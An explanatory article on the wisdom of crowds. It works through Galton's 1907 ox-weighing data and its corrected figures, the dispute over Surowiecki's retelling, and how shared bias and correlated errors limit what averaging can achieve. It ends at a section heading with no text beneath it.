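# The wisdom of crowds: Galton's ox, collective judgement and the value of diversity

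## What a crowd's judgement is, and what it is compared with

The wisdom of crowds is the idea that when many people judge the same thing, combining their judgements often gives an answer closer to the truth than most of the individual judgements. The best-known case is from 1907, when the statistician Francis Galton analysed 787 guesses at the weight of an ox and found that the middle guess was within one per cent of the true weight. In 2004 the journalist James Surowiecki gave the idea its popular name in *The Wisdom of Crowds* and applied it to stock markets, elections and internet search. The social scientist Scott Page has made the stronger claim that a team of people who think differently can solve problems better than a team of the best individuals.

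In this literature, a crowd is any set of people who each answer the same question, whether or not they meet or talk. An aggregation rule combines their answers into one, called the collective estimate. Suppose five people guess the weight of a bullock that weighs 600 kilograms.

| | Guess (kg) | Error (kg) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 585 | −15 | 225 |
| Ben | 605 | +5 | 25 |
| Carla | 610 | +10 | 100 |
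| Dev, a cattle dealer | 620 | +20 | 400 |
| Eva | 730 | +130 | 16,900 |
| Mean of the five | 630 | +30 | 900 |
| Median of the five | 610 | +10 | 100 |

The mean is the sum of the guesses, 3,150, divided by five. The median is the middle guess when the five are sorted by size. Counting overestimates and underestimates alike, the members miss by 36 kilograms on average and the mean misses by 30, so the crowd does better than its average member. But four of the five members came closer to the truth than the mean did.

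### Estimating, choosing and searching

Guessing a weight is an estimation task. The answers are numbers, so they can be wrong by a little or a lot, and an overestimate can offset an underestimate.

Voting between options works differently from averaging guesses. Suppose someone asks the same five people whether the bullock weighs more than 615 kilograms, and each votes in line with his or her guess. Ana, Ben and Carla vote no, Dev and Eva vote yes, and the majority is right. The mean guess of 630 would have given the wrong answer. In a vote, Eva's enormous overestimate counts for no more than Dev's small one, and only each voter's chance of picking the correct option matters. Mathematical results about such votes are called jury theorems. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, note that several of these theorems carry the optimistic message that, in suitable circumstances,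 many people deciding together outperform a few people or one.

Searching for a better solution is different again. A team that wants a shorter delivery route or a cheaper design gains nothing by averaging two routes. Its members propose solutions, try them, and build on each other's attempts, and they lose only time when they drop a bad proposal. Landemore (2009), in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, makes a similar division for politics, treating majority voting as a tool for prediction and deliberation as a tool for solving problems. Her reason is that people who talk can throw out bad input, whereas a vote counts it along with the good.

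Results from one task may not hold for another. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) studies choices between two given options and leaves the generation of options to other research, on the view that different processes suit different tasks. Most of the evidence that social influence can help a group comes from numerical judgements, and *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) says it is unclear whether those findings apply to choices between options.

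Surowiecki instead sorts problems into cognition, coordination and cooperation. His cognition problems include how many printers a firm will sell, who will win the Super Bowl and where a town should build its swimming pool. These are an estimate, a choice and something close to a search, and grouping them together makes it easy to cite success at one as evidence about the others.

### Error, bias and correlation

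An error is the difference between an estimate and the true value. Squaring it removes the sign and gives large errors much more weight. Eva's error is six and a half times Dev's, but her squared error is 42 times his. The average squared error of the five members is 3,530, and Eva's error contributes 3,380 of that.

The variance of the guesses is their average squared distance from their own mean, here 2,630. It measures how much the members disagree, and anyone can compute it without knowing what the bullock weighs.

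Now suppose all five people had learnt to judge cattle on a heavier breed, and every guess came out 40 kilograms higher. The mean would rise to 670 and its error to 70. The variance would stay at 2,630, since the members would disagree as much as before. The extra 40 kilograms are a shared bias, the part of the error that members have in common. Averaging cannot remove it, even if more people with the same training join the group.

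It takes a run of contests to tell a shared bias from a chance error. The mean in the original example is 30 kilograms too high, but without Eva's guess it would be 605, only 5 too high, so most of the error may be due to her mistake.

Error correlation is also defined over many contests, as the degree to which members tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. Suppose Ben and Carla, who overshot by 5 and 10 kilograms, undershoot the next bullock by 5 and 10. Their errors move together, and the average of their two guesses is off by 7.5 kilograms each time. If Carla had instead been off by 10 in the opposite direction from Ben each time, their average would have been off by only 2.5, even though neither of them would have been any better at judging cattle.

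Errors are independent when, given the truth, knowing one member's error doesn't help us predict another's. This requires more than members not talking to each other. Two people who have never met will share the same errors if they rely on the same faulty price guide. Researchers sometimes neglect this difference. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, think it reasonable to treat economists' forecasts as independent because the forecasters do not know each other's predictions. But economists read the same official statistics, so they can all miss the same recession.

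### What it means to beat the individuals

"The crowd beat the individuals" can mean that the collective estimate had a smaller error than the average member, or that it was closer than most members, the best member, or an expert chosen in advance. Dev would be such an expert if the onlookers at the cattle show had chosen him before anyone guessed, on the grounds that he deals in cattle.

| The crowd beats | Mean (off by 30 kg) | Median (off by 10 kg) |
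|---|---|---|
| the average member's error (36 kg) | yes | yes |
| more than half the members | no, only Eva | yes, three of five |
| the best member (Ben, off by 5 kg) | no | no |
| the expert picked in advance (Dev, off by 20 kg) | no | yes |

With the mean as the aggregation rule, only the weakest of these claims is true. A randomly chosen member would do better than the crowd four times out of five, but would do worse on average because Eva's error is so large.

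Two of the successes in the table follow from arithmetic and would occur with any set of guesses. As Siqueira Neto and Fontanari point out, the error of the mean can never exceed the average error of the members. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the members, because if the truth lies above the median, everyone who guessed below the median is further away. A researcher therefore learns nothing about a particular crowd by observing either result, but needs data to find the size of the advantage.

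Real crowds can behave like the five guessers. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collects economists' predictions every quarter. In one forecast of American gross domestic product, about 85 per cent of the 39 economists came closer to the true figure than the group's mean did, because four of the others were wildly wrong.

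That was an extreme case. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari examined 15,455 contests from the same survey, covering 20 economic indicators. The mean beat a majority of the forecasters in 67 per cent of them and beat every forecaster in 1.5 per cent; the median beat every forecaster in 2.6 per cent. The crowd's error averaged about 20 per cent of the true value, slightly better than the 22 per cent for a forecaster drawn at random but worse than the 15 per cent for the winner. They conclude that the crowd's reputation comes mostly from selective attention to its successes. Five contests can concern the same figure, forecast at different distances, so the evidence is weaker than the count suggests, but it is still far broader than a handful of anecdotes.

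A crowd's judgement can also be assessed by how close it is to the truth, whether or not it beats any individual's. Crowds do not always do well by this standard. In three guessing experiments that Siqueira Neto and Fontanari cite, the mean guess was off by 1.8 per cent for the length of a paper strip, 16.5 per cent for the number of sweets in a jar and 28.4 per cent for the number of pages in a book. The best individual guesses were off by 2 per cent or less in all three.

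Surowiecki himself switches between these standards. In his introduction he describes groups as "often smarter than the smartest people in them". A few pages later he reports that a class of 56 guessed the number of jelly beans in a jar. The jar held 850 beans, the group's estimate was 871, and one student did better. He accepts that a few members will usually beat the group on any given occasion, but says they will be different members each time. This changes the meaning of "best member" from the winner on the day to the person with the best record over many contests. The change is sensible, because nobody can know who won on the day until the answer is out. But whether some people do keep winning has to be tested separately for each kind of task.

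For someone who must decide whom to ask, the useful comparison is between the crowd and an expert picked in advance. Surowiecki's example is the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where a stuck contestant could telephone a friend chosen beforehand for cleverness or poll the studio audience. The friends were right almost 65 per cent of the time and the audiences 91 per cent. He concedes that the comparison would not survive scientific scrutiny, since friends and audiences did not always face the same questions. A clever friend may also not be an expert on the question that comes up.

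Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, offer a definition that covers everything between a random member and a chosen expert. They call a crowd wise if

E[(C − Y)²] ≤ E[(P − Y)²].

Here Y is the true value, C is a weighted average of the members' judgements, P is the judgement of one member drawn at random, and E is the average over many repetitions. If every member is equally likely to be drawn, the crowd is compared with the average member. Favouring members with good records in the draw sets a higher standard, and if one person is certain to be drawn, the crowd is compared with an expert picked in advance.

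Whether a crowd is judged wise can depend on the definition used. In 2011, Simmons and three colleagues published data on sports bettors whose predictions were systematically biased, as an example of a crowd that was not wise. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed the data under their own definition and found that the crowd, though not particularly accurate, did better than its individual members in every condition of the study.

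### Four things called diversity

Everyone in this literature agrees that diversity helps crowds at least some of the time, but they do not all mean the same thing by "diversity".

The *spread of estimates*, which Page calls prediction diversity, is the variance of the crowd's answers around their own mean. It describes one set of answers to one question, and a single bad guess can produce most of it. In the cattle example the spread is 2,630, of which Eva's guess contributes 2,000.

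*Uncorrelated errors* are a pattern across many questions. Davis-Stober and colleagues find that a crowd's advantage over its members is greatest when their judgements are as negatively correlated as possible, rather than independent. Adding a less skilled judge who differs from the rest can therefore be better than adding a more skilled one who resembles them.

*Cognitive diversity*, meaning differences in the information, methods and ways of seeing a problem that people bring to it, is one possible source of uncorrelated errors. Landemore illustrates the connection with three voters who must say whether each of 16 imaginary presidential candidates would be competent. One looks only at social policy and is right about 10 of them. Another looks only at fiscal policy and is right about 14. The third uses a mixture of both and is also right about 14. Their majority vote is right about all 16,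 because no two of them are wrong about the same candidate. Landemore says she built the example to produce this result. It shows that different methods can produce errors that cancel, but not how often they do. *The Diversity Gap*, a review of whether diversity makes for better science, describes the quantitative evidence as mixed, with some positive effects, many null ones and some negative ones.

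*Identity diversity* means differences in attributes such as sex, age, ethnicity or nationality. *Hidden figures*, a paper on diversity in science, holds that it frequently brings cognitive diversity, since members of different social groups often have different experiences relevant to the task. Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray (2021), in *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?*, tested the connection on 33 people involved in the cod fishery of the western Baltic. Each drew a map of causes and effects in the fishery, and the researchers measured how much the maps differed. Socially mixed groups had more varied maps. However, the "identities" in this study were roles such as fisher, manager, scientist and tourism representative. People whose jobs involve different sides of a fishery could be expected to picture it differently, and the result does not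 show whether the same is true of men and women, or of Germans and Danes.

Different meanings of diversity are easy to confuse. *Collective Intelligence in Humans* (2012), a literature review, defines it as both differences in demographic, educational and cultural background and differences in how people represent and solve problems. Under that definition, a theorem about the variance of guesses can be mistaken for an argument about whom to hire. Applying the theorem to hiring requires evidence that people of different backgrounds think differently about the task and that this leads them to make different mistakes. The group also needs a way of combining their answers that makes use of the difference.

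### Surowiecki's four conditions

Surowiecki names four conditions that distinguish a wise crowd. They are best treated as hypotheses, some of which are easier to test than others.

- **Diversity of opinion.** Each person should have some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of known facts. This is cognitive diversity. If the claim is right, a crowd with more varied information should beat an equally able crowd with less.
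- **Independence.** The opinions of the people around them should not determine members' own opinions. This is weaker than statistical independence, because it does not exclude a common source. It implies that a crowd should usually do worse once its members can see each other's answers.
- **Decentralisation.** People should be able to specialise and draw on local knowledge. This is difficult to separate from diversity, since specialists with local knowledge are exactly the people who hold private information.
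- **Aggregation.** There must be some mechanism that turns private judgements into a collective one. Without it there is no collective estimate to assess, so the useful question is which mechanism works best. For the five guessers, the choice between mean and median decided whether the crowd beat the cattle dealer.

Surowiecki claims that a group which meets all four conditions is likely to be accurate, because every guess consists of information and error, and in a large, diverse and independent group the errors cancel and leave the information. This account omits shared bias. The guessers who learnt on a heavier breed could each have private information, work alone, know different things about cattle and average their answers correctly, and still miss by 70 kilograms.

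Surowiecki also requires the members to know something to begin with, though this is not on the list. On the day in 1986 when the space shuttle Challenger exploded, investors marked down the shares of the company that had made the faulty part further than those of the other contractors. He grants that a large group of children trading the same shares would probably not have picked out that company.

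## Galton's ox: the 1907 data and what they show

Francis Galton spent the winter of 1906–07 in the West of England for his health. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) quotes a letter in which Galton, then 84, told a nephew that a London November would "help to, or quite, kill me". He came across a weight-judging competition at the annual West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth and borrowed the entry cards once the organisers had finished with them.

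Galton (1907) described the competition's rules in *Vox Populi*, a two-page article in *Nature*. Competitors paid sixpence for a stamped, numbered card, on which they wrote their names, addresses and estimates of what a particular fat ox would weigh after a butcher had slaughtered and "dressed" it (removed the head, hide and innards). The closest guesses won prizes. The organisers issued about 800 cards. Galton discarded 13 as defective or illegible, converted the estimates on the other 787 from hundredweights and quarters into pounds, and sorted them by size.

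Galton thought the cards were excellent material because the fee discouraged practical jokes and the prizes gave people a reason to do their best. The competitors included butchers and farmers, some of them expert judges of cattle. He supposed that others relied on whatever information they could pick up and on "their own fancies". His main interest was democracy. He wrote that the average competitor was probably about as well fitted to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues, so the competition could serve as a small test of popular judgement.

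### The case for the middle guess

A week before the article appeared, *Nature* printed Galton's letter *One Vote, One Value*, which explains how he meant to interpret the cards. It concerns groups that must agree on a sum of money, such as a jury assessing damages or the council of a society making a grant. Each member has an equal vote and may propose a different figure. Galton rejected the mean because it gives "cranks" voting power "in proportion to their crankiness". Suppose eleven jurors favour damages of £100 and the twelfth favours £1,300. The mean is £200, twice what the other eleven favour, and the twelfth juror could raise it further by naming a larger sum.

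Galton preferred the middlemost estimate, the median, because a majority of voters would consider any lower figure too low and any higher figure too high. This argument does not depend on the estimates being accurate, and would apply equally well to a group whose members were all badly mistaken.

He also recommended that the jurors first talk the case over and then each write an independent estimate on a slip of paper. The foreman would sort the twelve slips and take the average of the sixth and seventh as the verdict. The rules at Plymouth did not call for discussion before the estimates.

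The crowd's estimate of the ox's weight, unlike a jury's award of damages, could be checked against a true value. Galton reported a median estimate of 1207 lb and a dressed weight of 1198 lb, so the "vox populi", or voice of the people, was 9 lb too high, an error of 0.8 per cent. He called this result "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" than might have been expected.

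### Hooker asks for the mean

Two weeks later a reader, R. H. Hooker, wrote to *Nature* that he wished Galton had also given the arithmetic mean. Using ten of the figures in Galton's table, he estimated it at 1196 lb, only 2 lb from the published weight of the ox. Hooker agreed that the median is useful when one or two cranks might sway a small group. He doubted that this applied to the ox, or that the guesses were a case of popular judgement at all, because buyers and sellers of English cattle agreed on a price by looking at the animal, and their livelihoods depended on judging it well. The physicist Oliver Lodge also asked Galton for the average of all the votes, according to *Lodge, Sir Oliver Joseph* (1907), the Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry for letters among Galton's papers.

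Galton answered Hooker on 28 March, in *The Ballot-Box* (1907), and gave the mean of all the cards as 1197 lb. He did not mention that this was closer to the ox's true weight than his median. He was pleased that so short a table had brought Hooker so near the right figure, but said Hooker had missed his main point, that a ballot must return the median. He added a practical argument that leaving out one card moves the median by only half a place in the ranking, but can change the mean a great deal in a short series.

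Galton's warning about cranks matters for juries and committees, but a single crank could have little effect on the mean of 787 estimates. On a jury of twelve, a member whose figure is 1,000 too high raises the mean by 83. At Plymouth, a card 1,000 lb too high would have raised it by 1.3 lb.

### Errors in the published figures

Some of Galton's published figures were slightly wrong. Wallis found this in the working papers at University College London. The organiser's letter gives the dressed weight as 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, which is 1197 lb. The middle of the 787 estimates, the 394th in Galton's ranked list, is 1208 lb.

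| | As published in 1907 | From Galton's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed weight of the ox | 1198 lb | 1197 lb |
| Median guess | 1207 lb | 1208 lb |
| Error of the median | 9 lb (0.8%) | 11 lb (0.9%) |
| Mean guess | 1197 lb | 1197 lb |
| Error of the mean | 1 lb | 0 |

In his handwritten draft, Galton had the right median and the right error, 11 lb, but had miscopied the ox's weight as 1198. The three numbers therefore did not agree, and the wrong one was changed in an attempt to reconcile them. Galton turned 85 that February, and Wallis suspects he was in a hurry to publish. He never noticed the mistake, and he repeated the wrong figures in his memoirs a year later. In the article's text, he also put the more widely scattered guesses above the median, but in his table they lie below it. The table also gives a deviation of 52 lb at the ninetieth percentile, where the estimate is 60 lb above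 the published median.

With the corrected figures, Galton's median is slightly less accurate than he thought, though still within one per cent of the true weight, and the mean is exactly right.

The ranked list also raises a difficulty for Galton's argument, because the figure that no majority could reject was not the correct one. Only one competitor guessed the true weight of 1197 lb, and that card stands 353rd in the ranking, so 352 people guessed less and 434 guessed more. In a vote on the true weight, a majority of 434 to 352 would have condemned it as too low.

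Galton's table also allows a rough comparison between the crowd and its members. It lists the guess at every fifth percentile, from the fifth to the ninety-fifth, and those 19 guesses miss the true weight by 44 lb on average. The average miss for all 787 people would be somewhat higher, since the table leaves out the most extreme guesses. The mean's advantage of 44 lb is far more than arithmetic alone guarantees. To the nearest pound, the mean was as close as the winning guess and closer than the other 786. The median missed by 11 lb, and interpolation in the table suggests that about 85 people, a little over a tenth of the crowd, came closer.

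### A lopsided distribution with fat tails

| Place in the ranking | Guess | Distance from the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1074 lb | −123 lb |
| Lower quartile | 1162 lb | −35 lb |
| Median | 1208 lb | +11 lb |
| Upper quartile | 1236 lb | +39 lb |
| 95th percentile | 1293 lb | +96 lb |

Half of the competitors guessed between 1162 and 1236 lb. Galton took half the width of that band, 37 lb, as his measure of spread. If the guesses had followed the bell-shaped normal curve, this would correspond to a standard deviation of about 55 lb. The statistician Karl Pearson later calculated the actual standard deviation as 61.9 lb in his biography of Galton, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* (1924). Since the mean was exact, the competitors' average squared error was equal to the variance of their guesses (the square of the standard deviation), about 3,830.

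The two figures for the standard deviation differ because the distribution has fat tails. More of the guesses lay very close to the centre or very far from it than in a normal distribution. Kurtosis, a standard measure of this, is 3 for a normal distribution, and Wallis found it to be 6.01 for the ox guesses.

The guesses were also lopsided. The lower quartile is 46 lb below the median and the upper quartile only 28 lb above it. Galton wrote that the competitors seemed to have erred normally at first, then magnified their errors when they guessed too low and shrunk them when they guessed too high. He admitted that he did not know enough about how people judge weights to say why. He suggested that they might have used a few different methods or formulae. That would be cognitive diversity, but the cards show only the spread of estimates, so they cannot confirm it.

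Hooker also suggested that experience in the cattle trade might bias the guesses. A butcher who buys live cattle loses money if he overestimates the meat, so years of trading might teach him to guess low, while a farmer who sells might learn to guess high. Hooker inferred from the low guesses in the table that buyers had perhaps outnumbered sellers at Plymouth. The full ranking does not fit this very well, since most competitors guessed too high, although the underestimates were larger.

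The mean did better than the median because of this asymmetry. The very low guesses pulled the mean 11 lb below the median, to 1197 lb, which happened to be the correct weight. Wallis points out that dropping equal numbers of the highest and lowest cards moves the mean towards the median and makes it less accurate.

Some of the mean's success was luck. If 787 people guess independently with a standard deviation of 61.9 lb, their mean will typically vary by about 2 lb from one such crowd to the next. Even with no shared bias, the mean would match the ox's weight to the nearest pound less than one time in five. A mean that was 3 lb out would have been almost as good evidence of the crowd's ability.

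Pearson thought that Galton could have made better use of his own table. The midpoint between the two quartiles is 1199 lb, and the midpoints of several other matching pairs of percentiles are also closer to the ox's true weight than the middle guess. On a symmetrical curve all these midpoints estimate the same centre, and some estimate it more reliably than the middle guess. But the ox guesses were not symmetrical, and Pearson knew the right answer when he made the comparison. He did not dispute Galton's rule for committees, and wrote in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of the same biography that Galton was "surely" right to prefer the median when people vote on a sum of money.

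### A crowd of experts?

The issue of *Nature* that carried Galton's reply to Hooker also carried an objection from F. H. Perry-Coste, of Polperro in Cornwall. He wrote that weight-judging competitions were very popular there and that he suspected the great majority of entrants were butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle. One local butcher's son, under thirteen, was already among the best judges in the district. Many competitors entered often, compared notes afterwards and used the results to correct their next guesses. To the extent that this was true of Plymouth, Galton had recorded a "vox expertorum", the voice of experts. Perry-Coste added that he wished most voters understood their business as well as these competitors did.

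Galton replied that he had inferred the presence of many non-experts because 800 competitors were too many for most to be experts, the guesses at both ends of the scale were abnormally wild, and people like to gamble, even on horses they know little about. He admitted that he had "no facts whereby to test the truth of my inference", and suggested that future cards include a line for the competitor's occupation. In his memoirs of 1908 he conceded more, writing that the share of practised judges at Plymouth "undoubtedly surpassed" the share of ordinary voters who are versed in politics.

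Only one of Galton's reasons rests on the guesses themselves. About one competitor in twenty guessed more than 123 lb too low, an error of over 10 per cent, and it is hard to believe that a butcher who often made such mistakes would stay in business. We would expect fat tails like these if skilled judges produced the tall centre of the distribution and amateurs produced the extremes. But such a mixture fits Perry-Coste's account as well as Galton's, because we cannot tell from the shape alone how many competitors were skilled.

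The competitors were in any case good at the task individually. Half of them guessed within about 40 lb of the correct weight, an error of little more than 3 per cent. If Perry-Coste was right, the data still show that averaging can improve on the judgement of competent people. But they are then poor evidence that a large group can make up for its members knowing little about a subject, which is the case that matters most for Galton's comparison with voters.

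### Surowiecki's version and the quarrel over it

The ox is famous today largely because Surowiecki opens *The Wisdom of Crowds* with it. In his account, Galton graphed the guesses to see whether they formed a bell curve, then calculated that their mean was 1,197 lb, for an ox that weighed 1,198 lb. Surowiecki calls this judgement "essentially perfect". He follows it with Galton's remark about the trustworthiness of democratic judgement, but Galton had made that remark about the median.

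Surowiecki also writes in his introduction that Galton wanted to prove the average voter "capable of very little". Galton does not state this aim in his articles, though his comment that the result was better than expected suggests that he had low expectations. Surowiecki also treats as fact that many non-experts competed, which Galton had only inferred.

Before Surowiecki's book appeared, the economists David Levy and Sandra Peart had reprinted *One Vote, One Value* and *Vox Populi* in *Galton's Two Papers on Voting as Robust Estimation* (Levy and Peart, 2002). They discussed the two papers as work on voting and on estimates that a few extreme values cannot distort. In a new paper in 2007, they accused Surowiecki of misrepresenting Galton. *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, discussed the accusation and then included replies from both sides.

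Levy and Peart complained that Surowiecki described Galton as using the mean, when Galton had opposed it on principle as the voice of the people. Using the mean changed the crowd's answer from 1207 to 1197 pounds, and they asked whether someone had deliberately falsified the story. They also held that Galton never calculated a mean, and that the 1197 figure came from Pearson's 1924 biography of him.

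Surowiecki pointed out that Galton had given the mean in his letter of 28 March 1907, and that *The Wisdom of Crowds* cited that letter in its notes. Levy and Peart had not checked the notes, which was especially embarrassing because their paper was about how experts pass on false information. They admitted the mistake, withdrew the paper to rethink it and apologised. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had repeated their claim on the website Econlib (2007), also corrected himself and apologised.

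They maintained the rest of their complaint, that a reader who knows the story only from Surowiecki learns nothing of Galton's defence of the median or his interest in majority rule. Surowiecki answered that Galton's preference was irrelevant to his book, which used the ox to show how powerful group judgements can be.

Surowiecki gave the right number, which is all his argument needs, but his account of Galton is misleading. Galton gave the mean only because Hooker had asked for it, and he defended the median in the same letter. The choice between mean and median also affects how strong the evidence is. According to Pearson's chapter, Galton had recommended the median for juries and committees as early as 1899, so the ox data did not influence his choice. Anyone who now prefers the mean for the ox already knows that it came closer. Choosing the rule after seeing the answer makes a crowd look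 wiser than it would if the rule had to be chosen beforehand.

Caplan suggested that Surowiecki would want the mean because it can be more accurate than every individual guess. The median of an odd number of guesses is always somebody's guess, so it cannot beat the best one. The ox does not illustrate this difference, because one competitor also guessed the mean, 1197 lb. Neither side in the quarrel knew this, because both relied on the published weight of 1198 lb, and Wallis's corrections came seven years later.

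### How much one competition can establish

Galton ended *Vox Populi* by asking the larger cattle shows to keep their cards and lend them out for study. He noted that the numbers on the cards would show whether a set was complete.

With 787 independent guesses, individuals' chance errors mostly cancel, so an exact mean suggests that the crowd had little shared bias about this ox. Another ox might have carried less meat than its outline suggested, and nearly everyone would then have guessed too high. Galton had results for only one ox, and more guesses about it would not have shown how often this happens. That would take results from competitions with many different oxen.

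We also cannot use the cards to compare the crowd with an expert picked in advance. If they had included the occupation line that Galton later proposed, he could have checked whether the butchers' average was more accurate than everyone's, or how a randomly chosen butcher would have done. We know that one competitor's guess equalled the mean, but not whether anyone could have identified that person before the ox was slaughtered.

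The task also favoured accurate guessing. Farmers and butchers handled cattle every day, and regular competitors learned the true weight after each contest, so they could correct any habit of guessing high or low. Voters rarely get such practice on political questions. The sixpenny fee, which Galton valued because it kept out jokers, probably also kept out people who thought they had no hope of winning. Voters do not pay to vote and win no prize for being right, so the competitors were an imperfect stand-in for them even if Galton was correct about how many were amateurs.

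Finally, the case became famous because its result was so striking, so it may not be typical of such competitions. Galton's short papers in *Nature* won quick attention, but Pearson wrote that such papers did this "too often at the cost of later oblivion". Wallis thinks that the economists Bates and Granger, whose 1969 article began the modern study of combining forecasts, would very likely have cited the ox if they had known of it. It reached a wide public only in 2004, when Surowiecki wanted a single example of how good a group's judgement can be. Shows in the West of England often held such competitions, and a book on the wisdom of crowds would probably not have opened with one in which the mean was 60 lb out.

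## Why averaging works, and how shared errors limit it

At Plymouth the average competitor missed the ox's weight by at least 44 lb, while the mean of all the guesses was exactly right. Averaging helps less when a crowd's members share more of their error, so the kind of diversity that matters here is uncorrelated errors.

### The expected error of a mean

Yaniv et al. (2012) treat a person's estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. Suppose n people judge the weight of every ox in a long series of contests. Person 1's error in any contest is b₁ + e₁, where b₁ is the bias, the amount by which that person overestimates on average, and e₁ is the random error, which changes from ox to ox and averages zero.

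The error of the mean is the mean of the members' errors:

B + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

B is the average of the n biases. To find the expected squared error, we square this expression and average it over all the contests. Squaring gives B², the square of the chance part, and a cross-term that averages zero because the chance errors do. Multiplying out the square of e₁ + … + eₙ gives n² products. In n of them a chance error multiplies itself, and the average of such a product is that person's variance. In the other n(n − 1), one person's chance error multiplies another's, and the average is the covariance of that pair. Dividing by n² leaves

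expected squared error = B² + V/n + ((n − 1)/n) × C

where V is the average variance and C is the average covariance.

B² is the contribution of shared bias. It does not contain n, so a larger crowd does not reduce it. Personal biases can still cancel within B. If one judge usually guesses 20 lb too high and another 20 lb too low, their average bias is zero.

Averaging reduces the V/n part, which halves when the crowd doubles. V describes how much one person's errors vary over many oxen, not how much the crowd's estimates of a single ox vary.

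The covariance term is zero for a single judge and approaches C as the crowd grows. C is positive if people tend to overshoot on the same oxen, zero if their errors are independent, and negative if one person tends to overshoot when another undershoots. If everyone has the same variance V and every pair has the same error correlation r, C is rV.

### What a small correlation costs

Suppose each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 60 lb, close to the figure for the Plymouth guesses, and nobody is biased. V is then 3,600. With 787 independent judges, the expected squared error of the mean is 3,600/787, or 4.6. Its square root, which we can call the typical error, is about 2 lb.

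An error correlation of 0.1 is so weak that a plot of two judges' errors against each other would look like a shapeless cloud. But it raises C to 360, the expected squared error to 364 and the typical error to 19 lb. Ten judges with the same correlation have a typical error of 26 lb, so adding the other 777 reduces it by only 7 lb.

| Number of judges | Independent errors | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.1 and a shared bias of 20 lb |
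|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 lb | 60 lb | 63 lb |
| 10 | 19 lb | 26 lb | 33 lb |
| 100 | 6 lb | 20 lb | 28 lb |
| 787 | 2 lb | 19 lb | 28 lb |
| No limit | 0 | 19 lb | 28 lb |

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent judges would do as well as the correlated crowd. Call this number k. Independent judges have an expected squared error of V/k, so

V/k = V/n + ((n − 1)/n) × rV = (V/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

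and therefore

k = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

For 787 judges whose errors have a correlation r of 0.1, the equivalent number of independent judges, k, is 787/79.6, or about 10. As the number of judges grows, k approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.5, even a crowd of millions is equivalent to fewer than two independent judges.

A shared bias of 20 lb adds 400 to the expected squared error of a crowd's average, whatever the crowd's size. For the 787 correlated judges, it raises the average's typical error from 19 to 28 lb. If their errors were otherwise independent, the bias would raise it from 2 to 20 lb and account for nearly all of the error.

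A correlation of 0.1 between judges' errors is very hard to detect from one contest. The shared part of the errors moves all the guesses together, so it hardly affects their spread. At a single ox, the standard deviation of the guesses would be about 57 lb instead of 60. Galton's exact mean is some evidence that the correlation at Plymouth was low, because independent judges would produce an exact mean about nine times as often as judges with a correlation of 0.1. However, the ox's fame makes it a selected case.

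A much larger set of guesses shows how big a shared error can be. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed 1.2 million entries to competitions run by the Dutch chain Holland Casino at the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors guessed how many small objects filled a transparent container shaped like a champagne glass, and the closest shared €100,000. The guesses were extremely skewed, so the researchers preferred the geometric mean, which averages them on a logarithmic scale. It was 19 per cent too low in 2013, 32 per cent too low in 2014 and 86 per cent too high in 2015. With more than 150,000 players each year, individual players' chance errors should have cancelled out almost completely, so nearly all the remaining error was shared.

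A single year's result could not show whether the players had a constant bias or errors that were correlated on that occasion. The crowd guessed too low in the first two years and too high in the third, which suggests that much of the error was not constant. The container held imitation pearls in the first year, pearls and diamonds in the second, and casino chips in the third. An organiser who adjusted the crowd's third answer upwards, based on the first two years, would have made it even worse.

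### Bracketing

We can see the benefit of averaging two judges' estimates without statistics. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, say that two estimates bracket the truth if they fall on different sides of it. Suppose the true value is 100 and the estimates are 90 and 120. The estimates miss by 15 on average, but their average, 105, misses by only 5.

| Guesses | Average of the two errors | Mean guess | Error of the mean |
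|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 120 | 15 | 105 | 5 |
| 110 and 120 | 15 | 115 | 15 |

The judges are equally accurate in both rows. When their guesses fall on either side of the truth, their errors partly cancel. When both guess too high, the mean's absolute error (its distance from the truth) equals the judges' average absolute error. Averaging still reduces the second pair's squared error a little, because squaring gives more weight to the larger error, from the guess of 120. The reduction is the square of half the gap between the guesses, which is 225 for the first pair and 25 for the second. This is a special case of Page's diversity prediction theorem.

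When two guesses bracket the true value, their mean beats the better guess only if the larger error is less than three times the smaller one. If the true value is 100, guesses of 90 and 120 have a mean of 105, which is closer than either guess. But guesses of 90 and 140 have a mean of 115, which is further off than the guess of 90.

The average of two estimates never has a larger absolute error than the average judge, and it has a smaller one whenever the estimates bracket the truth, meaning that they fall on either side of it. A single case of bracketing in a series of questions is therefore enough to make averaging more accurate overall. Larrick and Soll suspected that people miss this and expect the average of two estimates to be no more accurate than the average judge. Their experiments showed that this mistake was common in a range of tasks. It is understandable, because the expectation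 would be correct if judges never bracketed the truth.

Two independent judges who are each as likely to guess too high as too low will bracket the truth, with one guess above it and one below, half the time. If a shared bias leads each of them to guess too high four times out of five, the rate falls to 32 per cent. A positive correlation between their errors also lowers it.

### People who never met but read the same newspaper

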